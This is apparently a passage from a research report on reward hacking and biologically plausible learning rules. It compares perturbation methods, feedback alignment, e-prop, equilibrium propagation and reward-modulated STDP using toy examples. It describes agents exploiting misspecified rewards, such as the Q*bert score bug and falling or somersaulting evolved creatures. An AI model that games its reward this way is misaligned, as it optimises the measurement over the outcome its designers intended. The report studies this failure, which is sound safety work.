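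Even so, the method works if training lasts long enough. After ten passes through the training images, Inoue's small network reached 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 97.4 percent for backpropagation. After about 450,000 updates on large batches, it reached roughly 97 percent, within about a percentage point of backpropagation's best. Deeper networks were harder to train, and one with five hidden layers reached 73.1 percent after ten passes.

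Nudges of finite size also change the objective slightly. Inoue notes that the rule then follows the gradient of a smoothed objective, the average performance of all the networks that the nudges could produce. This could matter for an exploit that depends on exact weights. Suppose the exploit in the one-neuron example earns a reward of 1.2 only when the weights are exactly right, nudges spoil it half the time and leave a reward of 0, and the honest behaviour earns 1.0 under any nudge. The smoothed value of the exploit is 0.6, so the rule favours the honest behaviour even though the exploit has the higher measured reward. With small enough nudges, the rule favours the exploit instead. Evolution strategies, which some researchers use to train language models, rely on the same kind of estimate.

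Node perturbation adds the noise to each neuron's summed input instead of to its weights:

Δw = η × (R′ − R) × Σₜ ξₜxₜ / σ²

Here xₜ is the presynaptic activity at time t, and the sum is an eligibility trace. Because a neuron's inputs add up, the learner can work out what a change in the total would mean for each weight, so it has fewer changes to try. Lansdell, Prakash and Kording (2019) point out in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem* that the method is equivalent to REINFORCE when the noise is Gaussian. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) builds on this connection by combining noise at the neurons with a policy gradient.

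Node perturbation's advantage over weight perturbation depends on the task. *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation* (Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer, 2022) cites an earlier analysis of simple linear networks with N inputs and M outputs, where each trial was a single time step with random inputs. Weight perturbation was slower than exact gradient descent by a factor of N × M, and node perturbation by a factor of M. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the factors are 1,000 and 10. But when a trial lasts many time steps, node perturbation needs fresh noise at each step, while weight perturbation keeps the same change to the weights for the whole trial. In the paper's own analysis of a repeated input sequence, the two methods converged equally fast, and longer trials left node perturbation with a larger final error.

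Node perturbation also needs information that may be unavailable in a physical network. Noise from early layers travels forward, so a later neuron's activity varies with that noise as well as its own. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that the rule has to know each layer's own noise, which is hard to separate from the rest.

### Feedback from the chosen action

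Attention-gated reinforcement learning, or AGREL, reduces the noise by telling each neuron how much it contributed to the chosen action. Pozzi, Bohté and Roelfsema (2018), in *A Biologically Plausible Learning Rule for Deep Learning in the Brain*, extend it to networks of any depth in a version called Q-AGREL. Its update has four factors:

Δw = η × pre × post × δ × fb

The network predicts a reward q for each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The chosen output unit then sends a signal back through feedback connections, and fb is the amount that reaches the postsynaptic neuron. The network then broadcasts δ = r − q, the reward minus the prediction for the chosen action. A neuron that did nothing to support the action receives little feedback, so its synapses hardly change.

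Pozzi and colleagues show that the rule's weight updates equal those from backpropagating the prediction error of the chosen action only. Feedback connections change by the same amount as their forward counterparts, so a pair that starts equal stays equal without weight transport. On three image-classification tasks, one with 100 categories, the rule performed comparably to supervised backpropagation but needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as many passes through the data.

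Q-AGREL reduces the error in a network's reward predictions, and the network earns more reward by acting on them. In the one-neuron example, the network would learn to predict a reward of 1.2 for the exploit and 1.0 for the intended task, so it would usually choose the exploit.

AuGMEnT, or attention-gated memory tagging, is a related rule for tasks that require several actions before a reward arrives. It also combines a broadcast prediction error with feedback from the chosen action. This error, δ, can be positive when expected reward rises, much as in temporal-difference learning.

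### Random feedback

Feedback alignment keeps the backward pass but gives up on accurate weights. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, multiplied the output error e by a fixed random matrix B instead of the forward weights:

Δw = η × (B e)ⱼ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the presynaptic activity and (B e)ⱼ is the random feedback that reaches neuron j. In a nonlinear network, the slope of the neuron's activation function also multiplies the update. Each neuron receives its own error signal, but the signal contains no information about the forward weights.

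At first the random feedback is useless, and its angle to the true signal averages about 90 degrees. But the output layer learns by the exact gradient, and its weights come to resemble the fixed feedback. The angle shrinks, so the hidden layer starts to receive useful errors. With one neuron per layer and B = 1, the hidden weight moves the right way when the output weight is positive and the wrong way when it is negative. Most starting points lead to a good solution, but a small region leads to a bad one. On handwritten digits, Lillicrap and colleagues measured a test error of 2.1 percent for feedback alignment and 2.4 percent for backpropagation.

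In *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nøkland (2016) sent the output error straight to every hidden layer through separate random connections. This removes the step-by-step backward pass, although each layer still has to wait for the output error.

These results don't extend to every network. *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) found that feedback alignment learned poorly in a five-layer network. Lansdell and colleagues report failures in very deep networks and in networks with a narrow bottleneck layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their convolutional network reached 76.9 percent accuracy with backpropagation and 72.4 percent with direct feedback alignment. When they used node perturbation, a slow but unbiased method, to train only the feedback weights, and used those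 weights to train the network, accuracy rose to 74.8 percent.

For a reward-trained agent, e could be the output correction from REINFORCE, r(aₖ − yₖ). The output layer would then follow the policy gradient, and only the hidden layers would depart from it. Where such a learner ends up depends on which of its possible stopping points are stable. *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* (Chu and Bacho, 2023) observes that the points where feedback alignment can stop correspond to extrema of the error function, and that alignment with the gradient determines whether those points are stable. In the paper's experiments, though, good alignment sometimes coincided with poor performance.

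In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) show the role of stability in a simpler setting. They reversed the sign of the gradient descent update for the synapses of some neurons, as might happen in a brain with several kinds of plasticity. The resulting weight changes are not the gradient of any objective, yet they are zero at exactly the same points as in gradient descent. In a network with two weights whose product should equal 1, gradient descent can settle at either (0.5, 2) or (2, 0.5), both perfect solutions. When the second weight's update is reversed, nearby weights still converge to (0.5, 2) but move away from (2, 0.5).

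Larger networks tolerated some reversed neurons, but no more than half of those in the output layer. In certain nonlinear networks, the reversal sped up learning because it let the weights escape places where gradient descent stalls. The work concerns supervised learning, but it suggests how a distorted rule could affect reward hacking. If an exploit corresponds to weights that the rule makes unstable, the learner will drift away from it even though no other behaviour earns more reward. The intended behaviour could be unstable in the same way.

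### Cutting the gradient through time

In a recurrent network, neurons feed back into one another, so a spike now can affect the output much later. Backpropagation through time handles this by storing the activity at every step and sending errors backward through the whole sequence. It isn't local in time, and its memory requirement grows with the length of the sequence. As Pes, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Traces Propagation*, describe, several three-factor rules approximate its gradient by

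Δw = −η × Σₜ Sⱼ(t) × εᵢⱼ(t)

The eligibility trace εᵢⱼ is updated as the network runs, so past activity does not have to be replayed. The learning signal Sⱼ takes the place of the third factor. In e-prop, the best known of these rules, the trace combines a fading record of presynaptic spikes with a measure of how close the postsynaptic neuron was to firing. The learning signal is a weighted sum of the current output errors, delivered to each neuron through fixed connections.

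E-prop leaves out the effects that a neuron has on later outputs through other neurons. This omission can reverse the sign of an update. Suppose more activity in neuron A raises reward by 1 directly but also excites neuron B, which lowers reward by 3 a moment later. The total effect is −2, so following the true gradient would weaken the input to A, but a rule that counts only the direct effect would strengthen it.

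RFLO (random feedback local online learning) leaves out much the same credit as e-prop, but in networks whose neurons have continuous firing rates, and it delivers errors through random connections. MDGL (multidigraph learning) restores part of what e-prop drops. Its neurons also send local chemical messages that depend on cell type, so a synapse can receive some credit for effects that pass through a neighbouring neuron. All three rules assign distorted credit, though MDGL distorts it less than e-prop. OSTL exactly matches backpropagation through time for a recurrent network with a single layer. Pes and colleagues note that e-prop and OSTL keep one trace for every synapse, which takes a lot of memory in large networks.

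Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *How Gradient Estimator Variance and Bias Impact Learning in Neural Networks* that both bias and variance in gradient estimates can impair learning on the training data, but that a moderate amount can improve performance on new data. The best amount depends on the network and the task.

### Letting the network settle

Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding get their error signals from the network's own activity. In equilibrium propagation, the network first settles into a stable state for a given input. A weak force of strength β then pulls the output toward a better value, and the network settles again. Each connection compares the joint activity of its two neurons in the two states:

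Δw = (η/β) × (sᵢsⱼ after the pull − sᵢsⱼ before it)

Every quantity in the update is available at the synapse, and β is the same everywhere. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, class the rule among methods that recover the exact gradient only under certain conditions or in a limit. Here the limit is a vanishingly weak pull. For one linear neuron with an input of 1, a weight of 0.5 and a target of 1, the gradient step is 0.5 times the learning rate. With β = 1, the output settles at 0.75 and the rule gives half the correct step. With β = 0.1, it gives 91 percent. Only the size of the step is wrong in this example, but in a network with several layers the shortfall can differ from weight to weight, which also changes the direction of the step.

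In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and dedicated error units carry the difference between the prediction and the actual activity. When a teacher fixes the output at its target, the activities in between shift until the total squared error is as small as possible. Each weight then changes by

Δw = η × errorⱼ × xᵢ

where errorⱼ is the remaining error at the postsynaptic neuron and xᵢ is the presynaptic activity. The update approaches backpropagation's as the network's output comes close to the target. Away from that limit, the network reduces the sum of all its prediction errors, of which the error at the output is only one part.

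Both schemes assume that the network settles much faster than its input changes. Bredenberg and Savin point out that this prevents the slow internal activity that working memory and many movements require. Standard versions also need connections between neurons to be equally strong in both directions. Researchers have since shown that equilibrium propagation tolerates moderate differences in strength and that one form of predictive coding works without equal connections between layers.

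### Objectives for single layers

Forward-Forward abandons the single objective. The network sees positive examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels, and negative examples, which are inputs paired with wrong ones. Each layer tries to make a local quantity called goodness, usually the sum of its squared activities, high for positive examples and low for negative ones:

Δw = ± η × c × xᵢ × hⱼ

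The sign is positive for a positive example and negative for a negative one, hⱼ is the unit's activity, and c is a factor that shrinks once the layer separates positive from negative examples well. The update resembles a three-factor rule in which the broadcast signal is the type of example instead of a reward. It does not depend on what later layers do with the activity.

Other layer-wise schemes train each layer more directly on the task. In DECOLLE, as Pes and colleagues describe it, each layer has a fixed random readout and learns from that readout's error in predicting the correct answer. Signal Propagation trains each layer so that its response to an input is similar to its response to the correct label and different from its responses to other labels. PEPITA also runs only forward passes. It compares a layer's activity for the original input with its activity for a version altered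 by the output error, so its updates still depend on the global error.

Local objectives add a new place for misspecification. Suppose a robot has to turn toward its charger and earns a reward of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. It receives two independent signals: the charger's side, which is +1 or −1, and the room's lighting, which is irrelevant to the task and is +3 or −3. All four combinations are equally common. The first layer is one neuron with activity

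h = a × lighting + b × charger, where a² + b² = 1

The second layer turns the robot to one side if h is positive and to the other if h is negative. The measured reward equals the intended outcome, so the reward is not misspecified. But the first layer learns to maximize the average of h², which equals 9a² + b².

| a | b | Layer's objective | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
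| 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.5 |

As the layer gets better at its own objective, h increasingly reflects the lighting, and the robot's success falls to chance. A more elaborate second layer could still recover the charger's position in the third row, but in the last row h no longer contains that information. The layer's objective is a standard one, that of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Oja's rule from 1982 is a local learning rule for it. Bredenberg and Savin list Oja's rule among early models whose mathematical justification doesn't extend to networks with several layers. They also warn that when parts of a brain pursue separate objectives, progress on one could easily harm the others.

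Unlike in reward hacking, the measured reward is also low in this failure. An observer who saw only the reward would see an agent that had failed to learn, and changing the reward would not help as long as the reward did not affect the first layer's learning. The same mechanism can also hide a faulty reward. If the weak signal showed where an exploit was available and the strong one showed what the intended task required, the first layer would discard the information the agent needed to find the exploit. The agent would look well behaved until a change in its inputs made the exploit easier to detect.

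Forward-Forward is less exposed to this problem when its negative examples have wrong labels, because each layer must then keep the information that distinguishes right labels from wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, though, no one supplies correct labels. A designer might treat highly rewarded actions as positive examples, but then a faulty reward would directly enter every layer's objective. Any other criterion would be a second specification, which could have its own faults.

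| Scheme | Signal broadcast | Bias | What is optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | change in reward | none for very small nudges | measured reward, smoothed over nudges |
| Node perturbation | change in reward | none for very small noise | measured reward, smoothed over noise |
| AGREL, AuGMEnT | reward prediction error, plus feedback from the chosen action | none in Q-AGREL if feedback matches forward weights | accuracy of predicted reward for chosen actions |
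| Feedback alignment | output error, passed back layer by layer through random weights | yes, often shrinking during training | global objective, approximately |
| Direct feedback alignment | output error, sent to each layer through random weights | yes | global objective, approximately |
| e-prop, RFLO | current output error, sent to each neuron | yes, omits effects through other neurons | global objective, approximately |
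| MDGL | as in e-prop, plus local signals by cell type | yes, but smaller than in e-prop | global objective, approximately |
| Equilibrium propagation | weak pull on the output, spread by the network's activity | vanishes as the pull weakens | global objective in the limit |
| Predictive coding | prediction errors between neighbouring layers | vanishes as the output nears its target | sum of prediction errors in all layers |
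| Forward-Forward | whether an example is positive or negative | not an estimate of the global gradient | each layer's own goodness objective |

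## The argument that the learning rule makes no difference

Weight perturbation, REINFORCE and backpropagation arrive at their weight changes in very different ways. Trained on the same reward, though, they push the weights in nearly the same direction on average. It is a short step from there to the view that the choice between them can't matter for reward hacking. The full argument runs as follows:

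1. Misspecification is a fault in the measured reward, and it exists before any agent has learned anything.
2. An unbiased learning rule changes the weights, on average, in the direction that most increases expected measured reward.
3. Backpropagation follows the same direction, so the two kinds of rule have the same optima.
4. If an exploit is optimal under the measured reward, both kinds of rule reinforce it and both agents end up using it.

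Most of the trouble lies in the last step, which treats the best policy as the place where learning stops.

### A fault that exists before learning

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022; also appeared as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*) defines hackability using only the environment, the two rewards and the set of available policies. It makes "no assumptions about the path through policy space" that training takes. A new learning rule therefore can't make a hackable pair of rewards unhackable unless it also changes which policies the agent can represent.

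One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the measured reward counts only the attic. This pair of reward functions is hackable, but the harm depends on the robot's initial behavior. If the robot starts by cleaning nothing and learns to clean the attic, the measured reward and the value to the owner both rise from 0 to 1. If it starts by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen and switches to the attic, the measured reward still rises from 0 to 1, but the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1.

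*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking and hackability separately. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the measured reward does worse on the intended outcome than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. The measured reward is hackable if an optimal policy for it does worse in this way. Hackability therefore doesn't depend on the learning rule, but whether hacking occurs depends on which policy the learner reaches.

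### Why a broadcast reward follows the gradient

Williams proved that a neuron deep inside a network can follow the gradient using only a reward that every other neuron also receives. For an on–off neuron, the proof takes a few lines.

Take one neuron with input x, weight w and firing probability p, and hold all other weights fixed. Let Q₁ be the average measured reward on trials in which the neuron fires, and Q₀ the average when it stays silent. Then

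expected reward = p × Q₁ + (1 − p) × Q₀

The weight affects the reward only by making a spike more or less likely. Given that the neuron has fired, or that it hasn't, w has no further influence, so Q₁ and Q₀ don't depend on it. For the neuron in the one-neuron example, p changes with w at the rate p(1 − p)x, so

slope of expected reward = p × (1 − p) × (Q₁ − Q₀) × x

The local rule changes w by R × (a − p) × x, where R is the reward and a is 1 for a spike and 0 for silence. A spike has probability p and produces an average change of Q₁ × (1 − p) × x. Silence has probability 1 − p and produces an average change of −Q₀ × p × x. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

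average update = p × (1 − p) × (Q₁ − Q₀) × x

which is exactly the slope. Whatever later neurons do with the spike is already contained in Q₁ − Q₀. The neuron never computes that difference, but the reward supplies a noisy sample of it on every trial.

Williams proves the same for any number of such neurons and for other kinds of random output. If synapses have different learning rates, the average update no longer equals the gradient but stays within 90 degrees of it. In a network with loops and one reward at the end of an episode, each synapse adds up (a − p) × x over the episode in an eligibility trace that doesn't fade, then multiplies the total by the reward.

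Backpropagation has to sample rewards too. In a network with random outputs and deterministic inner neurons, the backward pass computes exactly how each weight affects the probability of the action taken. The learner then multiplies this by the reward the action earned. Williams shows that this product is also an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. The estimate has no noise from random inner neurons, but it still has noise from trying one action at a time.

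### The one-neuron agent at even odds

The figures for the one-neuron agent in this section were calculated for this report, not taken from published results. With Q₁ = 1.2 for the exploit, Q₀ = 1.0 and x = 1, the formula gives the same average update already found for R-max at even odds, which is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 0.05 times the learning rate. Backpropagation gives the same number through the chain rule, because expected reward rises by 0.2 per unit of p and p rises by 0.25 per unit of w. Weight perturbation measures the change in expected reward directly, from 1.0950 at w = −0.1 to 1.1050 at w = 0.1, which is also a slope of 0.05. *Small steps no more* (2025) derives the same formula for a learner that chooses between two actions.

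Adding a constant to both rewards leaves the average weight change the same, just as subtracting a baseline does. With rewards of 11.2 and 11.0, firing changes the weight by 5.6 and silence changes it by −5.5, which still averages 0.05. The constant adds noise, so a single update now typically differs from the average by 5.55 instead of 0.55. A designer therefore can't weaken the average push toward the exploit by raising every reward equally, but lowering the exploit's original reward from 1.2 to 0.9 would reverse it, to −0.025.

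The intended value of each behaviour appears nowhere in these calculations.

### Exploits found without backpropagation

If the argument is right, learners that don't use backpropagation should find exploits too, and they do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. The score serves as the measured reward, and no error signal passes backward through the candidates.

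In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and controlled by small neural networks. He wanted them to evolve ways to move over land, and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed without their developing useful limbs. Some added a somersault to get farther. Sims solved the problem by changing the measurement, so that scoring began only after each creature had lost the energy stored in its starting posture.

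In another case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that could learn from reward during an agent's lifetime, with neuromodulation changing their connections as the agent ate food or poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation so that agents would have to learn which ones to eat. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed by eating every second object. The capacity for neuromodulated learning did not prevent this exploit, though the case doesn't test a three-factor rule by itself because evolution shaped the networks.

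In the case closest to ordinary reinforcement learning, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018, *Back to Basics*) used an evolution strategy to train a network of 1.7 million weights to play Atari games. At each step they made 798 noisy copies of the network, played one game with each, and moved the weights toward the 50 best scorers. In Q\*bert, one trained network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Because of a bug, the game did not advance to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record for a learning algorithm was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. In a second solution, the agent repeatedly jumped off the edge so that an enemy would follow it, and the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn back the lost life.

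Backpropagation is clearly not necessary for reward hacking. How often other methods lead to it is harder to judge from Lehman and colleagues' collection, because they picked the best of 90 submissions. They suggest that exploits turn up under such different methods because a loophole is often easier to find than the solution the designer wanted.

### One optimum, several outcomes

The same Q\*bert experiment also counts against the argument. Only one of three training runs found the million-point bug, and the resulting network exploited it in 8 of 30 test games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained the network with a second evolution strategy, on the same game for the same amount of time, and none of those three runs averaged more than 12,775 points. Three runs per method are too few to show that the second method can't find the bug. Still, all six agents were trained to maximize the same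 score, and five of them learned other behavior. In most runs of another game, Seaquest, the agent only learned to dive to the bottom of the sea and shoot left and right until the oxygen ran out.

Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often ends with suboptimal policies, and that better optimization can change behaviour abruptly. They cite a simulated running animal that began cartwheeling under improved training and scored so highly that it broke the simulator.

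*Small steps no more* proves that, under the ordinary rule, the one-neuron agent's probability of choosing the best action tends to 1 for any constant learning rate, provided that each choice is rewarded immediately and no two choices have the same average reward. Williams had no convergence theorem in 1992, and believed that a neuron with positive rewards and no baseline might settle permanently on the worse action. It doesn't, because the updates shrink as the neuron becomes more certain. After t silent trials in a row, the chance of firing is still roughly 1/t divided by the learning rate. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the neuron keeps trying the exploit occasionally, and in the long run the agent always adopts it. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to actions described by shared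 features, under certain conditions. Neither result covers networks with several layers.

A small change to the rule removes this certainty. The natural policy gradient corrects for how strongly a weight change alters the policy, which for a single neuron means dividing each update by p(1 − p). The result is still a three-factor rule, because the divisor depends only on the neuron's own firing probability. Williams's theorem still applies, because it allows the learning rate to depend on the weights. Suppose the agent has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts at w = −4, where it tries the exploit once in 56 trials. With exact gradients, the natural rule raises the firing probability to 0.5 in 200 steps, while the ordinary rule needs about 3,100.

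Learning from one trial at a time gives a very different result. Under the natural rule, every silent trial earns a reward of 1.0 and lowers the weight by about 0.1, so the exploit rapidly becomes rarer. In 83 percent of cases, the neuron never fires and the agent never uses the exploit. In the rest, a single accidental try raises the weight to at least 2.7, and the exploit becomes the usual behaviour. The ordinary rule always ends at the exploit, even though the measured reward, the optimum and the sign of the average update are the same under both rules.

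Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this. With sampled rewards, the natural policy gradient has some chance of settling on any action, including the worst. They also show that a learner with no outside information can be certain of reaching the best action only if its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t. They describe the natural policy gradient as the prototype of PPO, a popular method that developers normally combine with backpropagation. So it is not obvious that the agent trained with backpropagation would find exploits more reliably.

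A baseline can also decide the outcome, although it leaves the average update unchanged. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran the natural policy gradient on a choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1. Depending on the step size, 5, 14 or 22 percent of runs settled on the worse action. Noise alone doesn't explain such failures, because two baselines that gave the updates equal variance led to different results in a second task, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 action, while all 15 runs with the higher one reached the best action. If the 0.7 action had been the intended behaviour and the action with reward 1 an exploit, the lower baseline would have looked like the safer design.

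Subtracting a baseline from the reward, the usual remedy, would remove this accidental protection. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient reaches the best action if the learner subtracts the expected reward, mainly because the updates become less aggressive. In the one-neuron agent, even a crude baseline of 1.0, the reward for the honest behaviour, is enough. Silent trials then don't change the weight, so the neuron keeps firing about once in 56 trials and the agent soon discovers the exploit.

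Designers who use backpropagation also have to choose a scaling and a baseline, so these results don't show that local rules inherently differ from backpropagation. They do show that training can lead to different outcomes even when the optimum is the same.

### Different networks, limited training and biased rules

The claim that the two kinds of rule share their optima needs qualifying, because they usually train different kinds of inner neuron. A broadcast reward can train an inner neuron in this way only if the neuron behaves partly at random, whereas backpropagation usually trains deterministic ones. Williams points out that the backward pass cannot in general pass through a random on–off neuron. Two agents with different learning rules will therefore often have slightly different networks. Their best policy may still be the same, because large weights make a random neuron almost deterministic,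 but their local optima can differ. Williams already reported that REINFORCE tended to converge to local optima, and that some of the more obvious reward functions had severe false maxima.

Training also ends after a limited number of trials. Suppose the one-neuron agent starts at w = −8, where it tries the exploit about once in 3,000 trials. If the weight followed its average path under the ordinary rule, with a learning rate of 0.1, the agent would take about 150,000 trials to reach the point where it tries the exploit half the time. A designer who stopped after 10,000 trials would see an agent that almost never misbehaved. Rules with the same average update but different amounts of noise can differ widely in how many trials they need in practice, and this matters a great deal for spiking networks.

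Finally, many local rules are biased. *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape* (Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann, 2015) proposes a rule called Kickback for networks with a single output. Each neuron combines one global error signal with its influence on the next layer, whereas backpropagation would use its influence along every path to the output. The paper proves that small Kickback updates improve performance if every neuron's total influence on the next layer is positive, but it offers no guarantee without some such condition. Kickback matched backpropagation on two robotics datasets, so a biased rule can work well. Other rules, such as reward-modulated STDP with an inaccurate baseline, add a drift that does not follow the reward gradient, and we cannot tell where that drift leads from the fact that the rules share an optimum.

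### What survives

Changing the learning rule does not repair a misspecified reward or change which of the available policies earns the most measured reward. Under any unbiased rule, the average weight change points toward higher measured reward, regardless of the effect on the intended outcome. A rule is therefore not safer just because it is local. Anyone who claims that a local rule protects against an exploit has to show that the rule's noise, bias or limited exploration keeps the agent away from the exploit without also keeping it from learning the intended task.

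The stronger claim, that both agents will end up with the same exploit, requires each rule, including its baseline and scaling, to converge to the best policy in the network it trains, and training to last long enough for this to happen. The exploit must also earn strictly more measured reward than every alternative. If two behaviours earn the same measured reward, Q₁ − Q₀ is zero and so is the average update, so which one the agent learns depends on its starting weights, the noise and the structure of its network.

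## When the rule adds a drift that reward did not ask for

The drift that an inaccurate baseline adds to reward-modulated STDP can be so strong that the agent learns a behaviour its measured reward discourages.

All figures for the one-neuron agent in this section, and the other small worked examples, are calculations made for this report, not published results.

### Two parts of an average update

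A three-factor rule changes a weight by S × e, where S is the broadcast signal and e is the eligibility trace at the moment the signal arrives. Both vary from trial to trial. Write each as its mean plus a deviation: S = mean(S) + s and e = mean(e) + u. Then

S × e = mean(S) × mean(e) + mean(S) × u + s × mean(e) + s × u

The deviations average zero, so the two middle terms disappear over many trials. The average of s × u is the covariance of S and e. This leaves

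average update = Cov(S, e) + mean(S) × mean(e)

In *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010) use this split to analyse a large class of three-factor rules. The covariance is positive when the trace tends to be large on trials with high reward, so it carries all the information about which behaviour leads to reward. The remaining product is the unsupervised bias. Shuffling the rewards among the trials would not change it.

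The bias vanishes if either mean is zero. R-max makes mean(e) zero, while R-STDP relies on its baseline to make mean(S) zero.

Gated Hebbian learning subtracts the mean from neither the trace nor the reward. In the one-neuron agent, the trace is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when it stays silent, and the broadcast signal is the raw reward. If the neuron fires on half the trials and earns 1.2 each time, the average update is 0.6 times the learning rate, because silent trials change nothing. Of that 0.6, 0.55 is bias, the product of the mean reward (1.1) and the mean trace (0.5). The remaining 0.05 is the covariance between reward and trace, which is the entire average update under an unbiased rule.

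Suppose the designer notices the fault and swaps the two rewards, giving 1.0 for the exploit and 1.2 for the intended task. The covariance changes sign, as it should, but the bias doesn't change.

| Reward for exploit (firing) | Reward for intended task (silence) | Covariance | Bias | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.275 | 0.325 | 0.05 |

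The connection strengthens in every row. Under this rule, the average update is the firing probability times the reward for firing, so the agent moves toward the exploit whenever the exploit earns any reward.

### Five neurons and a shifted signal

Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner measured how much bias a spiking network can tolerate. Five output neurons, not connected to one another, received the same 50 input spike trains. Each one-second trial presented the same input pattern, and the neurons had to respond with a particular pattern of spikes. The researchers generated this target by running the network with random weights, so they knew the network could produce it.

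Each neuron received a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its spikes matched its target. A neuron with a target of 30 spikes would score 0.8 if it fired 30 spikes that were each about 8 milliseconds off. The only reward was the average of the five neurons' scores, and every synapse received the same signal at the end of the trial. A neuron could therefore time its spikes perfectly and still receive a low reward because the other four scored poorly.

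The broadcast signal was the reward minus a running average of recent rewards, plus a constant C. By changing C, the researchers could set the signal's mean without altering which spikes led to more reward. They trained the network for 5,000 trials at each value of C, averaged the reward over the last 100 trials, and repeated this with 20 sets of patterns.

With no offset (C = 0), both R-STDP and R-max learned the target. An offset of about 25 percent of the reward's standard deviation was enough to stop R-STDP from learning. With an offset of −0.4 standard deviations, the R-STDP network scored worse after training than before. R-max lost some performance as the offset grew but still learned.

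An offset also makes individual updates noisier, so noise could have caused both effects. To test this, Frémaux and colleagues cut the learning rate from 1 to 0.06 and extended training to 80,000 trials, which lets random errors average out. R-max recovered, while R-STDP did not improve significantly. Smaller steps don't change the balance between the bias and the covariance, because they shrink both by the same factor.

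When a network receives the same input repeatedly, ordinary STDP without reward makes neurons fire earlier and earlier. Under R-STDP, the first spikes came before their target times with a positive offset, after them with a negative offset, and on target with no offset. The offset had no such effect under R-max. With an offset, the R-STDP network still learned, but it learned what unsupervised STDP favours, or the opposite when the offset was negative.

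This sensitivity remained when the researchers changed the balance between the two sides of the STDP window, made weight changes depend on the current weight, or rewarded the number of spikes instead of their timing. The network had only five neurons, but the split into covariance and bias holds for a network of any size. It also applies to Hebbian rules based on firing rates when a reward signal multiplies them.

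### Two tasks and one average

A running average of the reward keeps the offset near zero as long as the agent has only one task. Suppose tasks A and B occur in random order, equally often, and the network currently earns an average of 0.6 in A and 0.7 in B. The running average settles near 0.65, so the broadcast signal averages −0.05 in A and +0.05 in B. Each task therefore has an offset, although the overall mean is zero. The resulting bias pushes the weights away from whatever the Hebbian term favours in A and toward it in B.

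In the simulations, small differences of this kind grew until learning failed. In one run, R-STDP improved on both patterns for about 4,000 trials, while their rewards happened to be similar. Then one pattern began to earn slightly more than the other, and performance fell back to its pre-training level and didn't recover. R-max learned both patterns using the same shared average.

The remedy was a critic that kept a separate average reward for each input pattern. R-STDP failed on more than one pattern without the critic, but with it learned at least 32 together, as long as a single set of weights could produce them all. R-max also did better with a critic, because an accurate baseline reduces noise. The same held for a larger network of 350 inputs and 200 output neurons that had to trace two paths through three-dimensional space. In that network, presenting the tasks in blocks of 500 trials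 worked as well as a critic, because a running average has time to adapt when the task rarely changes.

People sometimes have similar trouble with mixed tasks. In one visual task, observers judge whether the middle one of three vertical lines is closer to the left or the right line. They improve with practice, but not when trials with two spacings of the outer lines are randomly mixed. Herzog, Aberg and colleagues (2012), in *Perceptual learning, roving and the unsupervised bias*, attribute this to a critic that can't estimate the reward for each type of stimulus separately. Mixing dissimilar stimuli does not hinder learning, so they propose that the critic can estimate separate rewards for those. *Perceptual Learning, Roving, and Synaptic Drift* (2012) reports a test in which one spacing was made easy and the other hard, so that their average rewards differed. Observers did not improve at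 either spacing. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't exclude other kinds of interference between tasks, such as one task disturbing the consolidation of another.

### When drift does little harm

A biased rule can still learn if its bias happens to suit the task. Frémaux and colleagues give the example of an animal whose place neurons connect to action neurons, and whose most active action neuron determines what it does. If rewards are rare and always positive, a rule that strengthens whatever connections were active just before a reward will usually strengthen the right ones. With other ways of encoding actions in spikes, it can be hard to tell in advance whether the bias will help.

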